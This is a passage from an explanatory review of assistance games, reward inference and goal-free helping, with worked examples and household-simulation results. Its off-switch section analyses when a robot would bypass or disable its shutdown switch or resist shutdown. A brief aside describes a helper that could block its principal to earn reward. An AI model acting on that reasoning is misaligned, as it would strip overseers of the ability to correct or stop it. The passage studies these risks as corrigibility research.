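An expert would make two staples. The robot would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25 and make far too many staples. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10. In the best equilibrium she does this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas an expert would do it only at exactly 0.5. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to violate the IRL assumption that they act like this expert.

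Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a human steered a robot around a grid before the robot took over. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a human who was trying to teach also visited other good spots. Over 500 random reward functions, the gap in reward between this robot and one that knew θ was smaller after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones. The robot used maximum entropy IRL in both cases, so the improvement came from the human's behaviour. But the simulated teacher knew how the robot learned, which most real people don't.

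Ana can teach her helper too. Suppose that she never makes mistakes, walks somewhere on the first afternoon, and gets a delivery at home on every later one. With γ = 0.9, the totals are:

| | Ana prefers coffee | Ana prefers books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to the café either way, and the helper always brings coffee | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| She goes to the library if she prefers books, and the helper takes the hint | 20 | 18 | 19 |
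| The helper knows her reward function | 20 | 19 | 19.5 |

If she prefers books, the walk to the library costs her 1 on the first day and gains her 9 over the following ones.

The last row is an upper limit. When the robot knows θ, the human has nothing to signal, and the game becomes an ordinary MDP in which a single planner chooses both players' actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) points out that no pair of strategies in the assistance game can do better than this planner for any θ, since the planner could copy them. A real helper with direct access to θ may still fall short of the limit, as the car that mispredicted its driver did.

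### A belief that cannot rise far enough

Lazarski and Fisac also show that ordinary IRL can leave a helper well below this limit. In their example, a human and a robot build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The human places the third and the robot places the fourth. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one on top and one at the side. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 1.

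Someone who wants the wide shape has only one good move, which is to put the block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so if she acts as though she were alone, she puts hers at the side half the time. Let b be the probability that the robot first gives to the wide shape. After it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to 0.4/1.2 = 0.33. That leaves the tall shape more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. The human can't prevent this by starting with the block on top, because the robot would then be sure that she wanted the tall shape. Whenever b is below ⅓, she has no way to get the wide shape.

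The formula already assumes a perfectly rational human, so a higher β can't raise the limit. More generally, if the first goal has k best moves and the second has those k plus others, for m in total, a shared move can raise the belief in the first goal from b to at most mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). A longer task might give the human more chances to show her goal, but here the robot acts after her first move.

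### Reading moves as signals

The robot can do better if it expects the human to think about how it will react. Lazarski and Fisac build this up in steps:

1. Start with a human who acts as if she were alone.
2. Work out how a literal robot, which takes her for such a person, would respond to each move, with some noise in its choices.
3. Work out which move would be best for a human who expects those responses.
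4. Give the real robot the assumption that the human chooses in this way.

For b = 0.2 and a literal robot with β = 1, step 3 gives these expected rewards:

| What the human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The two moves were equally good for someone who wanted the tall shape and was acting alone. Now putthe block on top is better because it removes the robot's doubt. So only people who want the wide shape put a block at the side, and the real robot's belief in that shape goes to 1 as the human becomes perfectly rational.

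This works only if no two goals share a best move and the move that signals the goal is part of the best joint plan. Ana's walk to the library fails the second condition because it lowers her reward by 1, which is why teaching brought the average to 19 and not 19.5.

The human also has to be rational enough. In the table's example, a human with β = 1 raises the robot's belief only to 0.31, which is no better than the literal robot's limit. At β = 5, the belief reaches 0.71. If the human expects the literal robot to choose very precisely, the differences in the table can become tiny, and she has to be much more rational to act on them. Lazarski and Fisac prove that when all the conditions hold, in the limit of perfect rationality, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies. Computing the pair takes about as much work as planning with a known goal.

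Earlier simulations found large gains without these conditions, but took much more computation. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) simulated a person and a robot cooking one of four recipes, when only the person knew which one she wanted. With β = 5, they cooked the right one 97% of the time when the robot read her actions as signals and 46% of the time with standard IRL. With β = 1, the rates fell to 29% and 24%, since very noisy actions make poor signals. In a simpler version with two recipes, the robot expected salad, and the person showed that she wanted soup by waiting when she could have added spinach.

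Signals also depend on a shared convention. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a blue button to ask for a blue object and a red button to ask for a red one. The reverse code would work just as well, but people tend to settle on matching the colors.

### People who aren't signalling

A robot that looks for signals will misread someone who isn't sending any. These are the average rewards in the block example, with b = 0.2 and a robot that always takes the action it thinks best:

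| | Robot expects signals | Robot expects none |
|---|---|---|
| Human signals | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Human acts as if alone | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The robot that expects signals is the better choice only if more than half of its users send them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that part of this pattern holds in every game with a shared payoff. A robot that misses a person's signals always does at least as well as one that sees signals when the person isn't sending any. The proof assumes only that the robot responds as well as it can to the human it expects, and that signalling to a robot that doesn't expect it doesn't worsen the outcome.

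They then used demonstrations from 60 people in a grid world with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some participants were just collecting points, while others knew that a learner would see what they did and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's points. The robot had to work out which of eight reward functions was correct. The literal robot was more accurate even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference in that group wasn't statistically significant.

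Part of the explanation is that people varied. Only 70% of the people trying to teach fit the signalling model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected signals fell to about 90%, but that drop was too small to explain its poor results with real people. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict actions better and still infer rewards worse, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of the boring task.

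Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that reads signals gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. Someone who wants the wide shape can't get it from the literal robot, but she can get either shape from the one that reads signals once she has learned how it reacts. This is a good argument for a robot that someone uses every day, but a weak one for a robot that someone encounters once without knowing that it reads signals.

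### Learning a convention by repetition

Players who haven't agreed on a convention may be able to learn one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play T rounds. The human's preference may change from round to round, though not in response to what the players do. In each round, the human sees her preference and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. Both then see the reward for that round, so the assistant can learn from sampled rewards as well as from the human's behaviour.

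They measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players got)

The best pair of policies is chosen with hindsight. One policy gives the human an action for each preference, and the other gives the assistant a response to each human action. The factor α sets how much of the best pair's total reward the players have to match.

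Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would average 0.9 a round, the players are guaranteed an average of at least about 0.57 in the long run. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall can take 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared code that lets the human announce a new policy through a string of actions, the rate improves to T^(1/2), and halving the shortfall can take four times as many rounds.

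The factor of 0.63 comes from the difficulty of computing the best policy. An assistant's policy assigns one response to each action the human could take, and the human chooses the action-response pair that best suits her current reward. With ten human actions and ten responses, there are ten billion possible policies. Adding a pair helps less when the policy already has good ones, and known methods use this property to find a policy worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, of the best. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised programs could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

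An assistant with low assistance regret can still do worse than one that can see θ. Suppose a human has two buttons to signal with and three equally likely wishes, each of which needs a different response. The best pair of policies can satisfy only two wishes, so an assistant that never satisfies the third can have no regret. An assistant that could see θ would satisfy all three. The guarantee also requires the human to follow her own algorithm, in which she rarely changes how she signals so that the assistant can keep up.

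### Help that doubles as an experiment

A helper's own actions can make the principal's behaviour more informative. When Ana has to walk, a trip to the café raises the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.566. If the helper offers her a lift to the library and she still goes to the café, the probability rises to 0.731, because distance no longer explains her choice. If she takes the lift, the probability falls to 0.269. The lift is also useful to Ana, so the helper can help her and learn from her choice at the same time.

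*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) builds a method on this idea. As in the Helper-AI problem, the helper commits to a policy in each episode and the human responds to it. For example, if the helper's policy is to unlock certain doors, the human faces a maze with those doors open, and her path is a demonstration in that maze. Each new policy gives the helper a demonstration in a new environment.

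If the human responds optimally and the helper can create any transition probabilities, some helper policy provably leads the human to respond in a way that determines a state-only reward up to an additive constant and a scale factor. The right policy depends on the reward function, which the helper doesn't know, so the helper can't choose that policy in advance. But it can use such a policy to check any particular guess at the reward function in a single episode. Few real helpers have this much control over the environment.

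Their algorithm needs less:

1. Pick a random reward function that fits all of the human's responses so far.
2. Plan the best joint policy for it, and commit to the helper's half.
3. Watch how the human responds, and rule out every reward function that doesn't fit.
4. Repeat.

The helper acts on its current guess about the reward and never explores deliberately. It learns when the human does something inconsistent with that guess. The average loss goes to zero if every harmful wrong guess can be detected this way.

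Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the algorithm in a 7 × 7 grid where a simulated human moved a cart towards three rewards and the helper could unlock two doors at a time. After a few episodes, a helper using the algorithm lost much less reward than one that had seen only the human's response to its first policy. With noisy humans, a Bayesian version also learned more from new mazes than from more demonstrations in the same maze. But planning is harder with noisy humans, because the policy that is best from one starting state may not be best from another.

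### When to ask

Ana's helper could also ask her what she wants. If it delivers one item, coffee is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p on average, where p is the probability of hypothesis C. Suppose that a question reduces the reward by 0.2 because it interrupts her, and that she answers correctly. Asking is then worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the helper should ask as long as p is below 0.8. Each trip to the café multiplies the odds of C by 1.303. After five trips p is 0.790 and the helper should still ask, but after six it is 0.830 and the helper should bring coffee without asking.

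Two changes to the example move this threshold a long way:

- If the helper delivers every afternoon with γ = 0.9, one answer is useful for good. Asking is worth 20 − 0.2 = 19.8, while bringing coffee for ever is worth 10(1 + p). If the helper would learn nothing more by watching, it should ask until p reaches 0.98, which takes 15 trips.
- If Ana answers as noisily as she chooses at her door, she names the right item only 73.1% of the time. For a single delivery, asking is worth 1.731 − 0.2 = 1.531, and one trip to the café is enough to make guessing better.

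### The off switch

A robot can also ask a human for permission to act, and the human may tell it to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, but it isn't sure what U is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

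The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. For example, suppose that the action is worth 4 with probability p and −6 otherwise:

| Robot's confidence p that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human always right | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.34 |
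| 0.90 | 3.00 | 3.60 | 3.18 |
| 0.95 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.39 |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 |

If the human is always right, waiting never does harm, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer and disappears when it is certain. If the human makes mistakes, a robot that is certain has a reason to bypass her. With a 10% error rate, waiting avoids a loss of 6 in nine out of ten bad cases and misses a gain of 4 in one out of ten good ones, so the robot stops waiting once p passes 0.931.

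When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how fast the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the human's decisions depend more on U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

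Direct access to the reward function therefore removes one reason to accept correction, but not necessarily all of them. U also depends on facts about the world, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human may know something the robot doesn't. A helper that knows exactly how much Ana likes coffee should still stop when she tells it to, because she may have noticed that the milk is off. A helper is dangerous when it is certain of a wrong function and also believes that it knows all the relevant facts, because it will attribute her objection to human error.

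A robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Making a robot safer by adding extra uncertainty about the reward also makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

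The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later finding by Garber and co-authors that private information can lead a robot to resist shutdown even when it shares the human's goals.

### When the helper is uncertain about the wrong things

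Uncertainty makes a robot accept correction only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and advises the robot. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

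The faulty robot is still uncertain, but it sees only good outcomes, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the game can earn in the rest. An off switch doesn't help if the robot is free to ignore it. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one, for an average payoff of 0.9. But a faulty robot will still bypass the switch if it can find a way to do so.

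Carey accepts the off-switch theorem but objects to relying on it, because a shutdown button is most needed when the designers have made a mistake somewhere else. Carey instead proposes a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the program is wrong, together with a robot that has no incentive to remove it. Uncertainty about the reward still improves decisions when the robot's model is right, and a designer can combine it with the shutdown module.

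*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks deference to the human and access to the off switch strictly above the task, so the agent's reason to accept correction doesn't depend on doubt about what people want. The paper also proves that accepting correction and being beneficial are independent, so a helper that stops whenever Ana tells it to may still bring her the wrong thing every day.

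A more basic objection is that the principal may not have a single reward function to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that some human values can't be compared on one scale, and that a helper unsure which function a person has still assumes that she has one. This matters less for coffee and books than for a choice between a career and a family. The best reply within the game is to add hypotheses, such as one under which Ana's answers depend on how the helper words the question, but this covers only the possibilities that a designer has thought of.

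Ana may not know her own reward function yet, even for small things. If the café starts selling a tea she has never tasted, the helper won't learn much by asking her about it and would do better to bring her a cup.

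## Comparing helpers that are told the goal, infer it or do without it

To measure how much a helper loses by having to infer its principal's goal, a researcher can run it three times: with the true goal, with the goal it infers, and with no goal or a random one. The planner, the principal and what the helper can see should stay the same. If the scores are T, I and N respectively, inference recovers a share (I − N)/(T − N) of the value of knowing the goal. After ten trips to the café, Ana's helper expected 1.93 from a delivery, compared with 1.5 if it guessed and 2 if it knew the goal, so it expected to recover about 87% of that value.

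One score is rarely enough to judge a helper. A fast helper may do things that the principal has to undo, or leave most of the work to her, so good experiments also count mistakes and the principal's own actions. Most of the experiments below use a goal, such as a laid table, which amounts to a very simple reward function that is 1 if the world matches the goal and 0 if it doesn't.

### Watching once, then helping

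In *Watch-And-Help*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison in simulated apartments. The helper watches a program-controlled principal do a household task once. The two then do the same task together in a different apartment, with a limit of 250 steps. A goal is a list of conditions, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. The goals come from five household activities and 30 types of condition, but the tests used combinations the helper hadn't seen in training.

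A neural network infers the goal from the demonstration. In tests with a single activity, 85% of the conditions it inferred were correct, and it found 96% of the true ones. A planner then decides how to help. Among helpers that couldn't see the whole apartment, the one with the true goal did best, and the same planner with the inferred goal still helped effectively. With a random goal, it did harm because it often undid what the principal had just done. Their goals conflicted in 40% of all episodes.

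The helper with the true goal also used a prediction of the principal's plan to avoid duplicating work, so its lead comes from better coordination as well as from knowing the goal.

Inference was much less accurate when a task mixed two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. Only 68% of the inferred conditions were correct. The average speedup was 0.21, where

speedup = (steps alone / steps with help) − 1

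But the principal finished 95.4% of these tasks when working alone and only 88.6% with help, a drop that a researcher measuring only speed would have missed.

Twelve people then took the principal's place in 90 trials. The three helpers ranked in the same order as before, but the one with a random goal did less harm. *Watch-And-Help* describes a helper that keeps putting a wine glass in the dishwasher when the principal wants it on the table. The simulated principal fought over the glass until time ran out. A person noticed the conflict and finished everything else before coming back for the glass. Tests with simulated principals can therefore exaggerate the harm from a wrong goal, at least when people can see what the helper is doing and work around it.

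### Inferring the goal during the task

A helper can't always watch a full demonstration before it starts. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, removed the demonstration, so the helper has to work out the goal while the task is under way. Their method works like this:

1. A neural network compares the starting state with the present one and proposes 20 goals.
2. For each goal, a planner predicts what the principal will do over the next 15 steps.
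3. When the principal acts, the helper drops every proposal whose predicted plan doesn't include that action.
4. When no proposals are left or the predictions run out, the network proposes 20 more.

The helper then looks for a useful subgoal. It values each one at

p × (steps saved for the principal) − (steps the helper needs) − (penalty for disturbing the apartment)

where p is the share of the remaining proposals that include the subgoal. Suppose that fetching a plate would take the principal 30 steps and the helper 10. Leaving out the penalty, the value is 20p − 10, so the helper fetches the plate only if p is above ½. If it is confident about the plate but not about which table to put it on, it can hand the plate to the principal. It can also return objects that turn out not to be needed.

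A helper that knew the true goal had an average speedup of 1.29, which means that a task that takes 100 steps alone takes about 44 with help. NOPA did best of the helpers that didn't know the goal. It beat a planner that committed to the single most likely goal, and its advantage was larger when the researchers trained the network on less data and the network's proposals were worse. When ten people played the principal, the ranking stayed the same and NOPA's speedup didn't change significantly.

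The figure of 1.29 is a useful reference point but not a strict upper limit for NOPA, because the helper that knew the goal used the older planner. The setting was also easy in that both players could see the state of the whole apartment and the task types allowed only 661 different goals.

### Training a model to explain actions

NOPA's network learned from thousands of episodes with known goals. Real households don't come with such labels, so Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained language models to infer goals without them. The model sees what the principal has done so far and proposes several goals, each with a probability qᵢ. Its training reward is

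Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

A planner or another language model estimates how likely the actions are under each goal, and P(goalᵢ) measures how plausible each goal was to begin with. The last term rewards the model for spreading its probability over several goals.

For a fixed list of goals, this reward is highest when the probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule. After Ana's first trip to the café, the correct probability of hypothesis C is 0.566. A model gets a reward of −0.172 for this answer, −0.181 for leaving both hypotheses at 0.5, and −0.741 for giving C a probability of 1. The model can therefore learn a suitable level of uncertainty without anyone telling it what Ana wants.

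The plausibility term also prevents a model from earning a high reward by always proposing a goal that includes every object in the apartment. Such a goal makes almost any action look purposeful.

In the household tests, the same planner received goals from different models:

| Where the goals came from | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained for this task | 2.3% |
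| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after MindZero training | 19.1% |

Keeping several hypotheses about the goal increased the speedup, which fell to 10.3% when the model proposed one goal at a time and to 5.2% without the term that rewards spreading probability across goals.

Twelve students then played the principal in four of the tasks. The trained model gave a speedup of 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash 23.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The untrained Qwen3-4B gave an average speedup of 2.6% but slowed people down on two of the tasks.

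In a separate grid world, the trained models reached speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave none. The goals those two models predicted changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up. This comparison is less fair, because only the trained models' instructions included the hint that the principal always picks up the nearer object first.

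Zhang and colleagues show that a small model can learn to infer goals about as well as a much larger one. They didn't test a helper that knew the true goal, so their results can't show how much worse a helper does when it has to infer the goal. We can't use NOPA's 1.29 for this either, because their helper couldn't see the whole apartment. The prompts also listed all the possible tasks, objects and destinations, and a helper in a real household wouldn't have such a list.

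### A house that only the principal can see

A helper can check 661 goals one by one, but most things people want involve too many possible goals for that. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The game is a simplified version of Minecraft in which only the principal sees the blueprint of a house. Both the principal and the helper can move, place blocks and break them. The space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. An action earns 1 if it brings the structure one step closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes it one step further away.

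They began with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns directly from rewards. Given the blueprint and building alone, PPO finished 96% of the house within five minutes. As a helper without the blueprint, it built almost nothing. Most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to leave the blocks alone. The reward was also very noisy because it depended partly on the principal's actions.

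One way to reduce the noise was to reward the helper only for its own actions. This helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous, because the helper might earn more reward by stopping the principal from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting:

1. A neural network reads the history of the game. It estimates the probability of each type of block at every position, and predicts the principal's next action.
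2. A tree search tries out sequences of actions in simulation. It draws the principal's actions from the network's predictions and averages the reward over the possible houses.
3. The helper takes an action that the search favours.
4. After a batch of games, training brings the network's predictions closer to the real blueprints and the principal's real actions. It also teaches the network to choose the actions that the search chose.

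If the helper thinks there is a probability p that a block belongs in an empty position, the expected immediate reward for placing it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so placing it is worthwhile once p is above ½, unless waiting or doing something else would be better. The helper needs very little information about the house to dig out the foundations, but a lot to add the final decorations.

These are the results on new houses with a simulated principal that imitated human players:

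| Helper | House completed | Principal's place and break actions | Share of house built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with its best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well in testing when it used only the trained network and skipped the search, because the network had already learned from the search during training.

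#### Choosing a simulated principal

The helper also needs a realistic principal to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people and compared several models with them. Programs that simply maximised reward built far too fast and predicted human actions badly. Programs that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, probably because their small errors accumulated. The best compromise was a tree search guided by the imitation model:

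| Builder working alone | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 42% | 80% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 17% | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 44% | 75% |

With the combined model as principal, they compared AssistanceZero with two helpers whose training was meant to resemble that of common AI assistants. One worked like autocomplete, predicting the principal's next action and taking it when confident. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

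| Helper | House completed | Principal's place and break actions | Share of house built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Autocomplete, then imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the principal 27% of her actions. But the helper that imitated an expert was a fairly weak baseline, because it learned from recordings of only about nine games. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out the training on human feedback that chat assistants usually get, since it is hard to judge a single step to the left or right on its own.

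#### The human study

In the human study, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation-trained helper, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained helper and 4.0 for the human expert.

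Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and they broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others. It does this because it is uncertain about the goal, and one broken block is evidence about the height of the whole wall.

The gap between 3.1 and 4.0 shows room for improvement, but it doesn't measure how much worse AssistanceZero does because it has to infer the goal, since the study didn't include a version that could see the blueprint. Adding one would be easy. The goal in this game is also unusually clear, because the blueprint is complete before anyone places a block and participants never change it.

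### When the principal says only part of what she wants

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a similar game for training language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over several messages, and another model would judge whether the task was done. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when a request was incomplete. It would also have less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would know the real task. The result would depend on how well the first model imitates a user and on whether the judge's description of the task includes what the user left out.

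*GOMA* (2024) tests assistants on incomplete requests in a household simulator. The simulated principal asks for help with only part of her goal and answers the assistant's questions. Twelve people also each worked with five assistants, including one based on a language model. They rated whether each assistant understood their goal and whether it communicated more than necessary. The second rating is needed because an assistant could learn almost everything by asking about every plate and fork. To measure the effect of leaving out part of the goal, a researcher could repeat the same scenarios with the whole goal in the first message.

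Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, come closer to a comparison of full and partial information. Their simulated principals have physical limitations as well as unstated goals. One is a child who can't reach high shelves, another uses a wheelchair, and a third is too frail to lift furniture. The helper sees only camera images from its own position and has to work out both what the principal wants and what she can't do. These are the shares of the target objects that the pair delivered in time (the average over all eight tasks is our calculation):

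| Helper | Average of eight tasks | Containers on high shelves | Moving house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 37% | 17% |
| Picks plans at random | 38% | 36% | 48% |
| Follows hand-written rules | 50% | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4 with a program that recognises actions | 53% | 49% | 69% |
| Follows hand-written rules and knows the goal | 67% | 69% | 76% |

The two helpers with hand-written rules plan in the same way, so the 17-point gap between their averages is an estimate of how much not knowing the goal hurts performance. This estimate is probably too high, because the helper that knew the goal also received the true identity of every object in view and the progress of the task.

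How much it helps to know the goal depends on the task. When the containers were on high shelves, knowing the goal raised the result from 45% to 69%. When the principal was moving house, even a helper following random plans nearly tripled the number of pieces delivered. All the furniture had to go into the truck, so there was little to infer, and the principal's problem was a lack of strength.

In the indoor tasks, only 25% to 47% of the objects that the GPT-4 helper delivered were ones the principal wanted, compared with 82% to 91% for the informed helper. In one task, a version that used GPT-4o to interpret the images was worse than having no helper. It tended to follow the principal around without fetching anything, and sometimes blocked her way. The tests date from mid-2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants, but the same comparison would work just as well with newer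 models.

### Helping without a goal

In one of these tasks, the principal used a wheelchair and furniture blocked the way between most rooms. The sensible first step was to clear a path, which would have helped her with almost any goal, but the language-model helpers often ignored the obstacles and carried objects themselves.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this kind of help into an objective. Their helper tries to increase the principal's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens. For a state s, it is

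E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

where A is a sequence of actions by the principal and S_T is the state she ends up in. The mutual information I measures how much the actions tell us about the final state, and the maximum runs over all the ways she could choose them. If actions have certain outcomes, this is simply the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. Opening a second door into the same room therefore adds nothing, and neither does opening a door that is too small for her.

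They tested the idea in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated principal and only the helper could move them. This experiment includes all three kinds of helper. When the principal started in the centre with a block on each side, the results over 100 trials were:

| Helper | Principal reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
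| Infers it from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers it from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

With a short and correct list of candidates, inferring the goal added about two thirds of a step, while doing without it added almost three steps. But the inferring helper often failed if its list was wrong or very long. It would push a block onto the square that the principal wanted to reach. She then waited beside it, which gave the helper no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. The average of 2.27 steps looks good only because it leaves out the half of the trials that ended this way.

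Computing empowerment takes too long in most realistic settings, so Du and colleagues also used a rough substitute, which simulates random actions and measures how widely the final states vary. In the grid, the helper using this substitute took more steps and occasionally put a block on the goal too. In a study with people playing Lunar Lander, the helper steadied the craft, and the players landed successfully more often. It didn't beat a helper that knew where they wanted to land.

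*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops a version that a helper can learn in larger environments, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. It measures the influence that the principal's actions have when she behaves as she normally does:

effective empowerment = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here aₜ is her action at time t and s⁺ is a randomly chosen later state. The helper doesn't need a model of how her goals lead to her actions, so it avoids the problems IRL has when that model is wrong.

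The paper also proves that a helper that increases effective empowerment raises a lower bound on the principal's reward if she is Boltzmann-rational, cares about the distant future and can eventually reach every state. This reward is an average over all possible reward functions, all treated as equally likely. The result is reassuring when a helper knows nothing about its users, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular person will benefit.

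#### A lift that Ana may not need

Suppose that the helper offers Ana a lift to the library, so that she no longer loses 2 by walking there. She knows that the library is open and chooses with β = 1. Each trip ends the afternoon and her choice determines where she ends up, so her effective empowerment is just the entropy of that choice:

| | Average reward if she has to walk | Average reward with a lift | Effective empowerment if she has to walk | Effective empowerment with a lift |
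|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers coffee | 1.86 | 1.73 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Ana prefers books | 0.73 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

If Ana prefers books, the lift raises her reward by one point but leaves her effective empowerment the same. If she prefers coffee, her effective empowerment triples but her average reward falls, because she goes to the library by mistake more often when the trip is easy. On the economists' account, she has private reasons for those trips and would be better off with the lift. The lift doesn't change the original measure in either case, since she could always reach both places.

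Empowerment can't guide a helper that can bring only one item to Ana's home, because she has only one option whether it brings coffee or a book.

The household experiments had the same problem on a larger scale. Alongside NOPA, Puig and colleagues tested a helper based on empowerment, which drew possible goals at random and worked on the subgoal they most often shared. Its speedup was low, because laying a table and filling a dishwasher have few steps in common. Helping without knowing the goal works best when one obstacle blocks many goals, and works poorly when the helper needs specifics, such as which plates to fetch.

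A helper could combine the two approaches. Du and colleagues point out that empowerment would have fixed the cases where their inferring helper got stuck. Once the principal had stopped beside the block covering her goal, a helper that switched to increasing her empowerment would have moved the block out of her way.
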